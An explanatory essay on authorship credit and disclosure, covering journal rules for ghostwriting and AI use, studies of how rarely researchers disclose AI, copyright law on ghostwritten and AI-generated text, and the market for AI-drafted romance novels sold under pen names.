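A paper must name as authors everyone who meets all four criteria and no one else. The fourth criterion was added after Wislar published his survey in 2011.

The ICMJE ties reward to exposure to blame, two of the functions of a name that Fisk listed. Wyeth had separated them by giving academics the credit while the company controlled the message. An academic who had only approved a draft might not have known why a particular study was missing from it. Requiring authors to answer for the work makes it riskier for them to sign something they don't understand.

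The ICMJE's rule does not require authors to write the paper. An academic who helped to interpret the data and criticised a draft thoroughly can meet the second criterion, and Leiblum's corrections would probably have been enough. The rule therefore allows a sort of ghostwriting, provided that it is disclosed. Someone who only helps with the writing does not qualify as an author, but the ICMJE wants that person thanked in the acknowledgements, with a note of what they did.

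The editors of the journal *Neurology* went further and required authors to name as a co-author any medical writer who had written the first draft or replied to reviewers. This rule would have put DesignWrite's staff in the list of authors, where readers would have seen them. It is probably the better rule for company-sponsored papers, since few people read acknowledgements closely.

Both rules are hard to enforce. The ICMJE lets authors decide who qualifies for authorship and tells editors not to settle disputes. *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* reports that *PLoS Medicine* wanted stronger penalties, including bans on future submissions by academics who lend their names. But two years after the Wyeth documents came out, the journal's editors saw few solutions in sight, as they wrote in the title of *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011).

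### The same rule for chatbots

The ICMJE's ban on chatbots as authors follows from the fourth criterion. The researchers are responsible for whatever a model writes for them, including any plagiarism, and they must also disclose that they used it. (European Union labelling rules, by contrast, exempt some AI-written text if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it.)

Authors have to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. They acknowledge AI help with writing in the acknowledgements, as they would a human writer's help, and describe AI used to analyse data in the methods section. ICMJE (2026) announced an expanded section on AI in January. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* says users should state which tool they used and why. ICMJE also warns that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

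Some journals ask for more. The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and its sister journals, updated its rules in August 2026. RheumNow, a rheumatology news site, reports that authors must give the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates they used it, and how and where they applied it. They may not use AI for references, clinical images, opinion pieces or letters. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) adds that authors remain responsible for accuracy. Other publishers want different details in different places. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) describes an attempt to agree on one format, the Vancouver Standard. Consultation on a draft is planned for late 2026 and early 2027.

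### How many researchers disclose

Very few authors appear to disclose AI use in their published papers. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals in all fields. In January 2025 about 70 per cent of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, and nearly 800 more did so by October. He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for a disclosure in the methods or acknowledgements, and found one in 76 papers, or about 0.1 per cent.

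Disclosure of AI use rose from 0.01 per cent of papers in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu also used statistical signs of AI writing to estimate how much of it the papers contained. They put the ratio of AI use to disclosure at about 40 to 1 for that quarter.

This does not mean that 39 of every 40 researchers using AI broke a rule. The statistical method estimates AI use across large groups of papers and cannot identify which papers used it. It also cannot distinguish grammar correction, which some publishers don't require authors to report, from writing the discussion section. The search would have missed disclosures that some journals collect in a cover letter or submission form. He and Bu also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some of the papers may predate the rule. Even so, a gap this large is hard to explain unless many researchers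 used AI without disclosing it.

The policies themselves seem to have had little effect. AI writing grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. About two thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with policies, which is roughly what one would expect if the policies did nothing, since about 70 per cent of the journals had one. (This is a crude comparison, because it ignores how many papers each journal publishes.)

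Asking authors directly works better. The BMJ Group, a British medical publisher, has required anyone submitting a paper to disclose AI use since April 2024 (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*). Their *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026) found that 5.7 per cent of 25,114 submissions disclosed AI use. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises a similar study of the JAMA Network, which found disclosures in 3.3 per cent of more than 105,000 submissions. Of those who disclosed, 68 per cent had used AI to correct or refine their language.

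These rates are many times higher than He and Bu's. The fields differ, and many of the submissions will never be published, but authors may also find it easier to tick a box for an editor than to tell every reader. The rates are still far below the 28 to 76 per cent of researchers who say in surveys that they use AI. Some of that gap is to be expected, because researchers who use AI may not use it on every paper. The JAMA team offered another explanation in *Author AI Disclosure*, their reply to a letter about the study: authors may disagree about what they need to disclose.

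Other researchers are probably afraid to disclose their AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reported this as a possible reason for He and Bu's result. SciELO's *The transparency paradox when using generative AI in academic research* describes a vicious circle in which researchers hide their AI use because of the stigma, and the stigma lasts because respected researchers never mention using AI.

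### Should authors have to disclose help with wording?

Some ethicists have responded by proposing to drop part of the rule. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues previously wanted disclosure to be compulsory. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025), they argue that it should be optional when a model only improves the grammar, style and readability of text a person has written. They do not extend this to new sentences and paragraphs written by a model.

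They reject three reasons for requiring disclosure of this kind of help. The first is that disclosure stops researchers taking credit for a machine's work, but nobody credits a spelling checker, and they expect AI editing to become just as ordinary. The second is that it helps readers judge a paper. Readers would need to know which sentences the model had changed, and a statement that ChatGPT "was used to improve readability" doesn't identify them. The third is that it helps editors enforce their policies, but no journal bans this kind of help, and editors have no reliable way to detect undisclosed use.

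Hosseini and colleagues also worry about fairness. Researchers who write in a second language have the most to gain from AI editing, and disclosing it could reveal to reviewers that English is not their first language. The group therefore suggests optional tick-boxes that become visible only after publication.

*Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct*, a reply in Science Editor to an earlier proposal by Hosseini and the ethicist David Resnik, argues instead that authors should declare all use of AI, precisely enough for readers to distinguish the author's original draft from the version the model modified. Few people would do this, because a researcher who repeatedly pastes paragraphs into a chatbot does not keep a record of every change. People soon stop taking a rule seriously when almost everyone breaks it.

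Fairness is the most persuasive argument for changing the rule, but it only supports hiding disclosures from reviewers. A journal could require everyone to fill in the tick-boxes but withhold the answers from reviewers until it had accepted the paper. The difficulty of enforcement is a weaker reason, because editors could rarely detect ghostwriters either, and it took lawsuits to expose Wyeth's. If the question is compulsory, an author who hides something at least has to lie, and readers can infer something from a blank answer. If disclosure is optional, a paper with no disclosure could have had any amount of AI editing or none.

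The harder problem is that authors would decide for themselves what counts as help. Drug companies and their academics politely called ghostwriting "editorial assistance". An exemption for help with wording would be reasonable for a researcher fixing her prepositions, but a researcher who gave a model six bullet points and called the result a polished draft could claim it too.

Even a complete disclosure of AI use would not reveal what made the Wyeth articles harmful. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* argues that declaring a tool does not settle who is responsible for using it well. If Wyeth had used a language model instead of DesignWrite, and the academics had named the model in their acknowledgements, doctors would have learned which software wrote the text but not that a drug company had chosen the conclusions.

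## What the law says about names, ghostwriters and machine text

American law generally leaves publishers free to hide who really wrote a book, although a medical journal can reject a paper for hiding its author. Pseudonyms are so common that the copyright statute sets a separate copyright term for them. Copyright in a pseudonymous book lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. If somebody records the author's real name with the Copyright Office, the copyright instead lasts for the usual term of the author's life plus 70 years.

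The general American rule, according to Krigsman (1983) in *Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act*, is that nobody has to name an author unless a contract says so. The artist Alberto Vargas sold his pin-up drawings to *Esquire* under a contract that did not mention credit, and a federal appeal court held that he had no right to it. The jazz promoter Norman Granz did better because his contract required a record to carry the words "Presented by Norman Granz". The record company kept the words but cut eight minutes of music, and a court held that it could not use his name to describe a recording he had not presented.

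### How a publisher comes to own a ghostwriter's words

Freelance writers in the United States own the copyright in a text as soon as they write it, and can assign it to somebody else in a signed document. The Stratemeyer Syndicate's writers did this with release forms.

The alternative is work made for hire, where the hiring party is the legal author. This covers whatever employees write as part of their jobs, as well as commissioned work if both sides agree in writing and the work belongs to one of nine categories, such as translations, textbooks and contributions to magazines. Novels and memoirs are not on the list, so a freelancer who ghostwrites one usually has to assign the copyright. A writer can generally cancel an assignment after 35 years but has no such power over work made for hire.

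A company can therefore be the author in the legal sense. Dwight Eisenhower finished *Crusade in Europe*, his account of the Second World War, in 1948. His publisher, Doubleday, renewed the copyright in 1975 as "proprietor of copyright in a work made for hire", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp* (2003). Readers who wanted the Allied commander's account of the war could ignore this legal designation.

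### Maquet, Dumas and the name on the cover

A French statute of 1957, as Krigsman describes it, gives authors the right to see their names on their work and to stop other people from claiming it. They can sell the copyright but not this "moral right", which lasts for ever and passes to their heirs.

Auguste Maquet argued for such a right a century too early. He was a young schoolteacher and playwright when he met Alexandre Dumas in 1838. Dumas then paid him 1,200 francs for a historical novel Maquet had written, expanded it and published it under his own name as *Le Chevalier d'Harmental*. They worked together for about ten years on books including *The Three Musketeers* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, but Dumas alone signed the novels. Simon (1919) tells the story in *Histoire d'une collaboration* using Maquet's papers, which Maquet's nephew had asked him to publish, so the book presents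 Maquet's side.

In an 1848 contract, Maquet gave up his share of the novels in return for about 140,000 francs and a stake in future plays. Dumas's theatre went bankrupt in 1851 and the payments stopped. In 1856 Dumas won 225,000 francs in another lawsuit but did not answer Maquet's requests for money. Maquet then sued him for payment or, failing that, for the return of his share of the novels and the right to put his name on their covers.

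Maquet's lawyer, Marie, argued that a writer can sell a book but not the right to sign it, which is part of the writer's person. On 3 February 1858 the court accepted that Maquet's contribution had been as important intellectually as it was profitable to Dumas. But it treated him as an ordinary creditor and refused to put his name on the books.

Accounts differ on how much Dumas had to pay Maquet. *Ghostwriters, Creators, Cheats* says 145,200 francs within eleven years, while Simon says the court awarded Maquet 25 per cent, which Dumas never paid. The 145,200 francs was probably the original debt, because it is close to what Simon says Dumas had promised in 1848 and comes to exactly 1,100 francs a month for eleven years, which looks like an instalment plan. If the 25 per cent was a share of that debt, Maquet won about 36,300 francs.

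Maquet never asked for credit in the contract because he trusted Dumas to give it eventually. An American court would probably still count this against him. He would have a much better claim under the modern French rule, since he could not have signed away the right to be credited. Winning might not have changed public opinion, however. Simon's father told him that the public would always consider Dumas the author of the *Musketeers*, whatever anyone proved, and in 2002 France moved Dumas's remains to the Panthéon.

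Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives authors a right to be named, but they have to assert it and can waive it in writing, so a ghostwriting contract can include a waiver.

The Act also lets people object to false attribution, which means naming them as the author of something they did not write. The politician and diarist Alan Clark used this right in 1998 against the *Evening Standard*, which had run a spoof diary under his name and photograph. The newspaper had named the real writer in the introduction, but the judge decided that many readers would still think Clark had written it. Because the right belongs to the person named, readers who feel misled by a celebrity's ghostwritten novel can't use it, and the celebrity has no complaint because she agreed to be named as the author.

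### When a name becomes unlawful

American courts have also protected people from unwanted credit. Krigsman describes a respected lawyer whose publisher wrongly credited him with writing a legal treatise that had more than two hundred errors. The court held that this was defamation.

The thriller writer Ken Follett made a subtler objection, about how he would be credited on a book he had worked on. Three Frenchmen, using the joint pen name René Louis Maurice, had written a true account of a sixty-million-franc robbery in Nice. Follett revised an English translation and agreed to the credit "René Louis Maurice with Ken Follett". By the time the American edition was due, he was famous for *Eye of the Needle* and *Triple*. The publisher, Arbor House, planned to put his name first, mention his two bestsellers, and leave Maurice off the spine.

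Follett sued to stop it, in a case usually called *Follett v. New American Library* after another publisher he sued. He relied on section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which forbids false statements about where goods come from. In 1980 the court agreed that the billing exaggerated his part. The court contrasted the drive of his own novels with the "comparatively flat" telling of this story, which had to stick to the facts, and worried about his reputation. It ordered the publisher to give both names equal prominence, with Maurice's first.

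The judge added that a credit misrepresenting someone's contribution would be illegal even if it was normal in the industry. Taken literally, this could have caused legal trouble for many celebrity novels. Krigsman doubted that courts would go that far and expected a contract to prevail even if it allowed a credit likely to mislead the public. Follett had agreed to a different credit, whereas a ghostwriter's client has agreed to the one on the cover.

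The Supreme Court narrowed such claims in *Dastar*, which also began with Eisenhower's memoir. Twentieth Century Fox had commissioned a 26-part television series based on the memoir, first broadcast in 1949, but did not renew the series' copyright, which expired in 1977. In 1995 the company Dastar bought tapes of the series, cut them to just over half their length, and sold them for $25 a set as its own production. Fox and its partners sued for "reverse passing off", which means selling someone else's goods as your own and is roughly what an uncredited writer would complain of. The lower courts awarded them twice Dastar's profits.

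The Supreme Court reversed the award. It held that the "origin" of goods means whoever made the physical product, and Dastar had made its own videotapes. The justices did not really dispute the objection that people who buy a novel care far more about its author than about who produced the physical copy. They rejected the argument because accepting it would bring the Lanham Act into conflict with copyright law, which lets anyone copy a work whose copyright has expired without giving credit. They also thought that tracing a work's origin could go on for ever. A video of the film *Carmen Jones*, for example, might have to credit Oscar Hammerstein for the musical, Bizet for the opera and Mérimée for the original story.

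*Dastar* involved an expired copyright, but later courts applied it more widely. Loeb & Loeb's *Atrium Group de Ediciones y Publicaciones SL* (2008) describes a dispute over books still in copyright. The plaintiffs owned the copyright in the contents, but the defendant had produced the physical books, so the claim that the defendant had lied about their origin failed.

Follett's complaint might survive *Dastar*, because he objected to getting too much credit, whereas Fox objected to getting too little. The Lanham Act still forbids sellers to suggest falsely that someone sponsored or approved their goods, and a novelist could try that argument against a publisher that used his name against his will. The Court also left room for claims over advertising that misrepresents a product's "nature, characteristics [or] qualities". A publisher that advertised a machine-written novel as the work of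 a human might face such a claim, at least from a competitor. Readers can't sue under the Lanham Act, which protects commercial interests, so they have to rely on consumer laws, as James Frey's readers did.

### A writer with nothing to sign over

A publisher can own a hired writer's words as a work made for hire or by assignment of copyright, but both depend on a human writer. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) points out that AI systems cannot produce works made for hire, because they are not authors and cannot enter into binding contracts. They also have no copyright to assign. A publisher that pays for a machine-written manuscript may therefore be buying text that nobody owns.

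The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested the position with a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, but One Thing Is Cert-ain* reports that his 2019 application to register it listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and Thaler only as the owner. He claimed the picture as a publishing syndicate claims the work of a hired writer. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023. An appeal court agreed in 2025, holding that a human must author a work "in the first instance".

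The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Thaler therefore lost for good, but the justices did not rule on whether a work made by AI alone can be copyrighted. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that they could still take up the question in another case. Thaler's case was unusually simple because he said the machine had made the picture on its own. Most people who publish AI-drafted books would say they contributed quite a lot.

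The Copyright Office does not think people become the authors of a model's output if they contribute only prompts. It relies partly on cases about people who commissioned work. In one, a charity conceived a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, but an appeal court held that these were only ideas, which copyright does not protect. By the same reasoning, a client who tells a ghostwriter what to put in a book is not its author in law, and owns the copyright only because the ghostwriter signed a contract. Someone who prompts a model does much the same thing as the client, but there is no ghostwriter to transfer the copyright to them.

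A woman who dictates her memoirs to a typist, by contrast, is presumably their author. The Office cites a similar case, in which a man was the author of a set of maps because he gave the printer such specific directions that the printer only had to carry them out.

To show that prompting is not like this, the Office gave Google's Gemini a long description of a bespectacled cat smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture included the spectacles and the pipe but not the detailed wooden setting, and it showed a human hand holding the newspaper. Running the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

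Some of the people who wrote to the Office disagreed. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that people should count as authors if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association compared someone who keeps prompting until the result is right to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. The Authors Guild thought it was more like spinning a roulette wheel until you like the number. The Office agreed with the Guild and added that copyright rewards originality, not hard work.

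The Office seems right about most prompts, but a cat picture is not the best example for judging a novel. Turning words into an image always takes some interpretation, whereas a writer's instructions for a paragraph can come so close to the finished text that she has written it herself. The Office accepts that better technology might one day give users enough control to be authors, but it also says that more automation could reduce their control. A model that can write a whole chapter from one line leaves its user with less to decide.

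Other countries' laws may differ. The British Act of 1988 defined the author of a computer-generated work as the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it.

### What a registration would protect

Since March 2023 the Copyright Office has told applicants to disclose AI-generated material if a work contains more than a trivial amount of it, and to describe briefly what the human author contributed. By January 2025 it had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material. One early case was the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, which combined human-written text with pictures made by the image generator Midjourney. Authors Alliance's *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the Office's conclusion that the comic as a whole qualified for copyright but the individual images did not.

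Suppose that a novelist writes a twelve-page synopsis of a thriller in 30 chapters. A model drafts every chapter five times, and she chooses the best draft of each. She then cuts four chapters, moves the murder from the middle of the book to the beginning, and writes a new last chapter herself. When she registers the novel, she should exclude the machine's wording and claim only what she contributed. The likely results are these:

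| Part of the novel | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The general idea of the plot | No | Copyright does not cover ideas, whoever has them |
| The wording of the 26 machine-drafted chapters | No | The model chose the words |
| Her choice of one draft out of five | No, by itself | The Office does not count picking a single output as authorship |
| Her selection and order of chapters across the book | Probably | Creative selection and arrangement can qualify |
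| The last chapter | Yes | She wrote it |

Anyone who copied the whole book without permission would infringe her copyright in the last chapter and probably in the arrangement. But a rival could probably copy one machine-drafted chapter word for word into his own thriller without infringing her copyright.

She might argue that the chapters also contain her detailed plot, since American courts sometimes protect a specific sequence of events as well as the exact words. The Office has accepted something like this argument for pictures. The artist Kris Kashtanova fed a drawing of a mask and roses into an image generator, and the Office registered whatever remained visible of the drawing in the result. A novelist who had a model change her own first-person story to the third person would have a similar claim. The claim is less clear for a synopsis, because it may only tell the model what to write.

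She could strengthen her position by rewriting the AI text. *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the Office's view that a person can modify AI material so much that "the modifications meet the standard for copyright protection". She would then hold copyright in her new sentences, but not in any machine-written sentences she left alone. Keeping her drafts would help if she ever had to show which sentences she wrote.

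The Office states that copyright protects a human author's original expression even if the same work includes AI-generated material, so people are wrong to say that any use of AI puts a whole book in the public domain. The Office also says that using AI to brainstorm or make a preliminary outline should not affect the copyright in what a person then writes. Copyright has never protected mere ideas, so someone who writes every sentence of a novel from a machine's plot can own all of those sentences, while the thriller writer owns very little of the text of her book, even though she invented its plot.

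Text that nobody owns can still be risky to copy, because a copier usually can't tell which chapters a machine wrote. The Copyright Office's public records may give a clue if the author registered the book and filled in the form honestly. Otherwise, the seller has good reason not to say, since competitors who learn that a chapter is machine-written may be free to copy it. A publisher buying the manuscript has good reason to ask. Copyright therefore encourages disclosure within the trade but discourages sellers from telling readers, so disclosure to readers is a matter for AI labelling statutes.

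## Books drafted by AI and sold under pen names

Coral Hart, a South African romance novelist, mentions her use of AI only when a sales platform requires it. She published 371 books in the 20 months up to October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026), and uses more than ten pen names besides Coral Hart, which is itself a pseudonym. Before that, she had written 90 books "the long way", by her own count in PublishDrive's *Brave New Bookshelf Episode 64*, a write-up of a podcast friendly to AI writing.

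Her sales are harder to establish. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a news report that she released more than 200 romances under 21 pen names in one year and sold roughly 50,000 copies, or about 250 a book. By October 2026 she estimated that she had sold more than a million books in digital, print and audio, and earned more than $1 million that year. The million books may include the novels she wrote without AI, or her sales may have grown enormously.

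### How Hart makes a novel

Hart starts with market research, because she aims most of her titles at particular groups of readers. She then decides on the concept, the style, the character details and an outline of each chapter. She says a chatbot will return "a flaming dumpster fire of trash" without this preparation.

Her system then generates the draft. She uses ChatGPT for dialogue, Claude for story structure, and Grok, which she calls "completely unhinged", for sex scenes. When she began, she had to generate books one paragraph at a time, using two or three prompts for each paragraph. Now she can draft a whole novel in one sequence.

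She considers the first draft generally bad. AI edits it for structure, then checks it for dropped plot threads, flat middles and characters whose eye colour has changed. Finally, a human proofreader removes any remaining phrases that sound like AI and does some rewriting.

Hart has described her role differently over time. According to PublishDrive's *Brave New Bookshelf Episode 49*, in 2025 Claude wrote the draft, editing software polished it, and Hart refined the voice and style at the end. In the later podcast, she warned that relying on AI for deep editing often creates more problems than it solves. By October 2026, AI was doing the deep editing, and the proofreader was the last person to work on the text. Hart may have changed her mind as the models improved, or the podcast may have overstated her role. Amazon would class the books as AI-generated either way, because a model wrote the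 first draft.

The process is very close to the Stratemeyer Syndicate's, except at the drafting stage.

| Stage | Stratemeyer Syndicate | Coral Hart |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Index cards or a few typed pages | Concept, style, characters and chapter outlines |
| Draft | One hired writer, in a week to a month | Several models, in one sequence |
| Editing | Stratemeyer, later his daughters | AI, then a human proofreader |
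| Credited author | House names owned by the firm | Hart's pen names |
| Books per month | About 2.7 | About 18.6 |

The last row comes from two simple divisions:

Syndicate: 800 books ÷ 300 months (1905 to 1930) ≈ 2.7

Hart: 371 books ÷ 20 months ≈ 18.6

The Syndicate's 800 books include some that Stratemeyer wrote before he founded the firm, so the figure overstates its output. Even so, Hart publishes about seven times as fast as a company with about twenty writers. She is also far below Amazon's limit for self-publishers, which is three titles a day (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*). At that rate, someone could publish 800 books in about nine months.

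Readers can't easily see this speed. If Hart spread her 371 books evenly over 21 names, each name would publish less than one book a month, a pace that a fast romance writer could manage without AI.

AI drafting also removes the ghostwriter who has opinions about the heroine, as Mildred Benson had about Nancy Drew. A model may well add things that Hart did not ask for, but she can cut them without an argument.

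### How much AI text is on sale

Hart is an extreme case, and her career is weak evidence about the rest of the market. To measure that market, Chakrabarty and colleagues studied self-published genre novels that came out on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. About 60 per cent were romances. One of the five biggest publishers gave them daily sales figures up to the end of June 2026.

They first excluded books with almost no sales, then drew a random sample of 15,000 from the rest, balanced by genre and release date. That left 14,419 novels with usable sales data. They bought the books, borrowed them from libraries or asked the authors for copies, so they could test the full text of each novel. Earlier work by the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel had relied on 1,000-word previews.

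The researchers ran every chapter through Pangram, an AI detector that splits text into short passages and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of its passages that Pangram did not label "Human Written". They described books that scored above 25 per cent as having "substantial AI text".

This threshold does not match Amazon's distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted text. A novelist who drafted a whole book and then had a model rework a third of it could be grouped with Hart. The results also depend on how often the detector is wrong.

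The table gives each group's share of the sample, with sales and revenue counted from pre-orders to 90 days after release.

| Detected AI text | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Above 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The average book with substantial AI text earns roughly half as much as the average book overall. The result is similar with a cut-off of 50 per cent, which reduces the AI group to 15 per cent of books and 7.1 per cent of revenue. Rogelberg reports that nearly 1,000 of the novels were more than 90 per cent AI-generated.

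These averages cover more than three years, during which the models improved greatly. Books with substantial AI text had almost no sales at the start of 2023, but by the second quarter of 2026 they made up about 20 per cent of copies sold in the sample. The researchers also ranked the sampled books within each genre to make top-25 lists. By the end of the period, 31 per cent of the new arrivals on these lists had substantial AI text.

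An author name could earn a lot without publishing quickly. The most successful one in the AI group brought in $1.7 million from just eight books, before Amazon took its share. The top single book made $643,000 from 80,431 sales. Only 311 of 824 authors increased their monthly output after their first book with AI text, but 287 of the 385 who went on to publish more AI text did. The researchers could count only the names on covers, so someone like Hart would appear in these figures as many less productive authors.

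None of the 14,419 books included a statement on whether it contained AI text, so a reader choosing between two romances had no information from either author about AI use. The authors may still have followed Amazon's rules by reporting their use of AI to Amazon, which does not publish those reports.

### What happened to everyone else's books

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI books have taken money from human authors because there are so many of them. Their most quoted evidence is that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by more than half.

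That comparison is weaker than it sounds because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. Every book in it was new in the first quarter, but most were old three years later, and old novels generally sell fewer copies. Revenue per book would probably have fallen even without language models.

The researchers also made a fairer comparison, counting only each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. Revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 books than for 2023 books in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it was lower in seven. The second result is better evidence of harm because it rules out the possibility that many unsuccessful AI books simply dragged down the average.

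The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text appeared last and was least common. Revenue for books without AI text rose by 35 per cent in that genre. This could be because AI books were crowding out the others, or because fantasy had become more fashionable. With only eight genres, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 for every group, which doesn't fit a simple decline.

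Novels without AI text held about 88 per cent of the top-25 places where AI books were rarest, compared with 63 per cent where AI books were most common. This difference is partly arithmetic, because when more of the candidates contain AI text, more of the 25 places will probably go to them.

Books without AI text also had a smaller lead in genres with more titles in Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that all these books compete for the same borrowers. Subscribers also lose only time if an unknown author turns out to be bad.

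The study shows that AI books have probably cost some human authors money, but not how much. The publisher that supplied the data competes with these books, though this is no reason to think the sales figures are wrong. The researchers acknowledge that readers may have gained from lower prices and more choice. They suspect that hiding AI use helps the books sell, but say they lack the data to test this.

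### When readers suspect a machine

Hart tells her critics that "Books are selling" and that readers return bad ones. But some readers do complain, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) looks at what they write when nobody has told them how a book was made.

Dibia collected reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories in late February and early March 2026, and focused on 863 reviews with one to three stars. A language model scored each review from 1 to 10 for how prominently the reviewer expressed suspicion that AI had written the book. Its instructions were not to count reviews that mentioned AI only because the book was about AI. A second model scored a sample of the reviews, and its scores almost always agreed with the first model's.

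Thirty-eight of the critical reviews, about 4.4 per cent, scored 5 or more. Thirteen of these were about books in the Generative AI category, where about 35 per cent of the 37 critical reviews suspected AI. Gardening had the next-highest rate, at 5.7 per cent, and its reviewers complained about machine-made pictures and authors who did not seem to exist.

Dibia distinguishes two kinds of accusation. Some reviewers call a book "AI-generated" when they mean that it is shallow or formulaic, as earlier critics might have called it hack work. Others give evidence, for example that a book is "filled with GPT responses", and sometimes several reviewers independently do so for the same book. The second kind is far more useful to shoppers, but those who look only at the star rating will miss it. The book that attracted the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned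 AI.

The study can't show whether readers mind novels drafted by AI, since none of the eight categories was fiction. It also can't show whether the reviewers' suspicions were correct. Dibia used Amazon's default order, which puts the reviews customers found most helpful first, so these are the most visible complaints, not a fair sample of readers. Still, if suspicion were common among buyers of bestsellers, it would probably appear in more than one in 23 critical reviews.

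Invented authors have also appeared in journalism. In August 2025 *Wired* and *Business Insider* removed articles, apparently written by a chatbot, that had run under the byline of a supposed freelancer, Margaux Blanchard. Another magazine's editor had become suspicious when he was pitched a story under that name about a Colorado mining town that he could not find. This is worse than inventing the novelist Penelope Ashe, because readers of a news story trust that somebody spoke to the people it quotes, and the byline is meant to identify that person.

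### Is a model only a cheaper ghostwriter?

Anyone who accepts house names has to take Hart's position seriously. She plans her novels in at least as much detail as Stratemeyer did and has a person check them before they go on sale. Her readers, like Nancy Drew's, get the kind of story they paid for. If it was acceptable to hide Benson, who deserved credit, it should be more acceptable to hide a model, because a model can't be underpaid.

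Hart also argues that readers are "buying feelings, not books". She points to the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thelyson Orelien, whose book had good reviews and strong sales until people accused him of using AI. It then lost its place on the shortlist for the Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, and his publisher confirmed in October 2026 that he had used AI. Hart asks readers who need a label before they dislike a book, "do you hate it, or do you hate AI?"

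This argument is convincing for a romance bought for its formula, but weak for a novel that wins the Goncourt, because that prize rewards a writer's skill, as John F. Kennedy's Pulitzer did. A reader can enjoy a novel and still think its author should not have won a prize for it.

Some people who pay for ghostwriting don't regard a model as an adequate replacement either. In *FIR #530*, Holtz and Hobson (2026) discuss a Financial Times report that the amount of poor AI writing on LinkedIn had increased interest in human ghostwriters. Holtz and Hobson wonder whether the clients had used AI badly. These clients worry about how they look, so their preferences are weak evidence about people who read novels on a Kindle.

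The comparison with ghostwriters also has to survive the ways in which a model differs from a hired writer.

The most obvious difference is volume. An author who employs a team of ghostwriters can publish more than one person could write, and Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that prolific AI pen names may win loyal readers in the same way. But unlike Hart, a syndicate had to find, brief and pay another person whenever it wanted to grow. This difference matters a great deal to rival authors and to shops trying to recommend books, but the existence of 370 other Hart novels does not by itself make any one of them more deceptive or leave its buyer worse off.

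Cost affects which books get published. A Syndicate book had to sell thousands of copies to cover the writer's fee, so somebody had to believe that children would want it. A novel that costs almost nothing to draft can be worth publishing even if it sells only 250 copies. Hart said on the podcast that she used one pen name to publish books with minimal editing and see how much readers would put up with. That experiment would have been expensive with human ghostwriters. Readers can no longer assume that someone spent real money or time on a book before asking them to do the same.

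A hired writer can also reveal the arrangement, as Benson, Leslie McFarlane and Theodore Sorensen all eventually did. Joshua Lisec, who has ghostwritten more than 110 books, discusses the trade openly and thinks there are many more cases like the cancelled novel *Shy Girl*, according to WGCU News (2026). Confidentiality agreements delayed these disclosures, sometimes by decades, but there was always a person who knew who had written the book and had a reason to say so. A model has no career to protect and will not reveal its role in a memoir. If Hart's proofreader says nothing, the only evidence may be in the text or in an AI company's records.

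When a writer has human help, it can still be unclear who used AI. Mia Ballard denies using it herself and blames an acquaintance she had hired to edit *Shy Girl*, but outsiders have little way of checking her account.

The complaint that the ghostwriter of *Nineteen Steps* deserved to be named on the cover, however, does not apply when a model drafts the book. Nobody is denied credit for drafting Hart's novels, unless one counts the writers whose books the models learned from.

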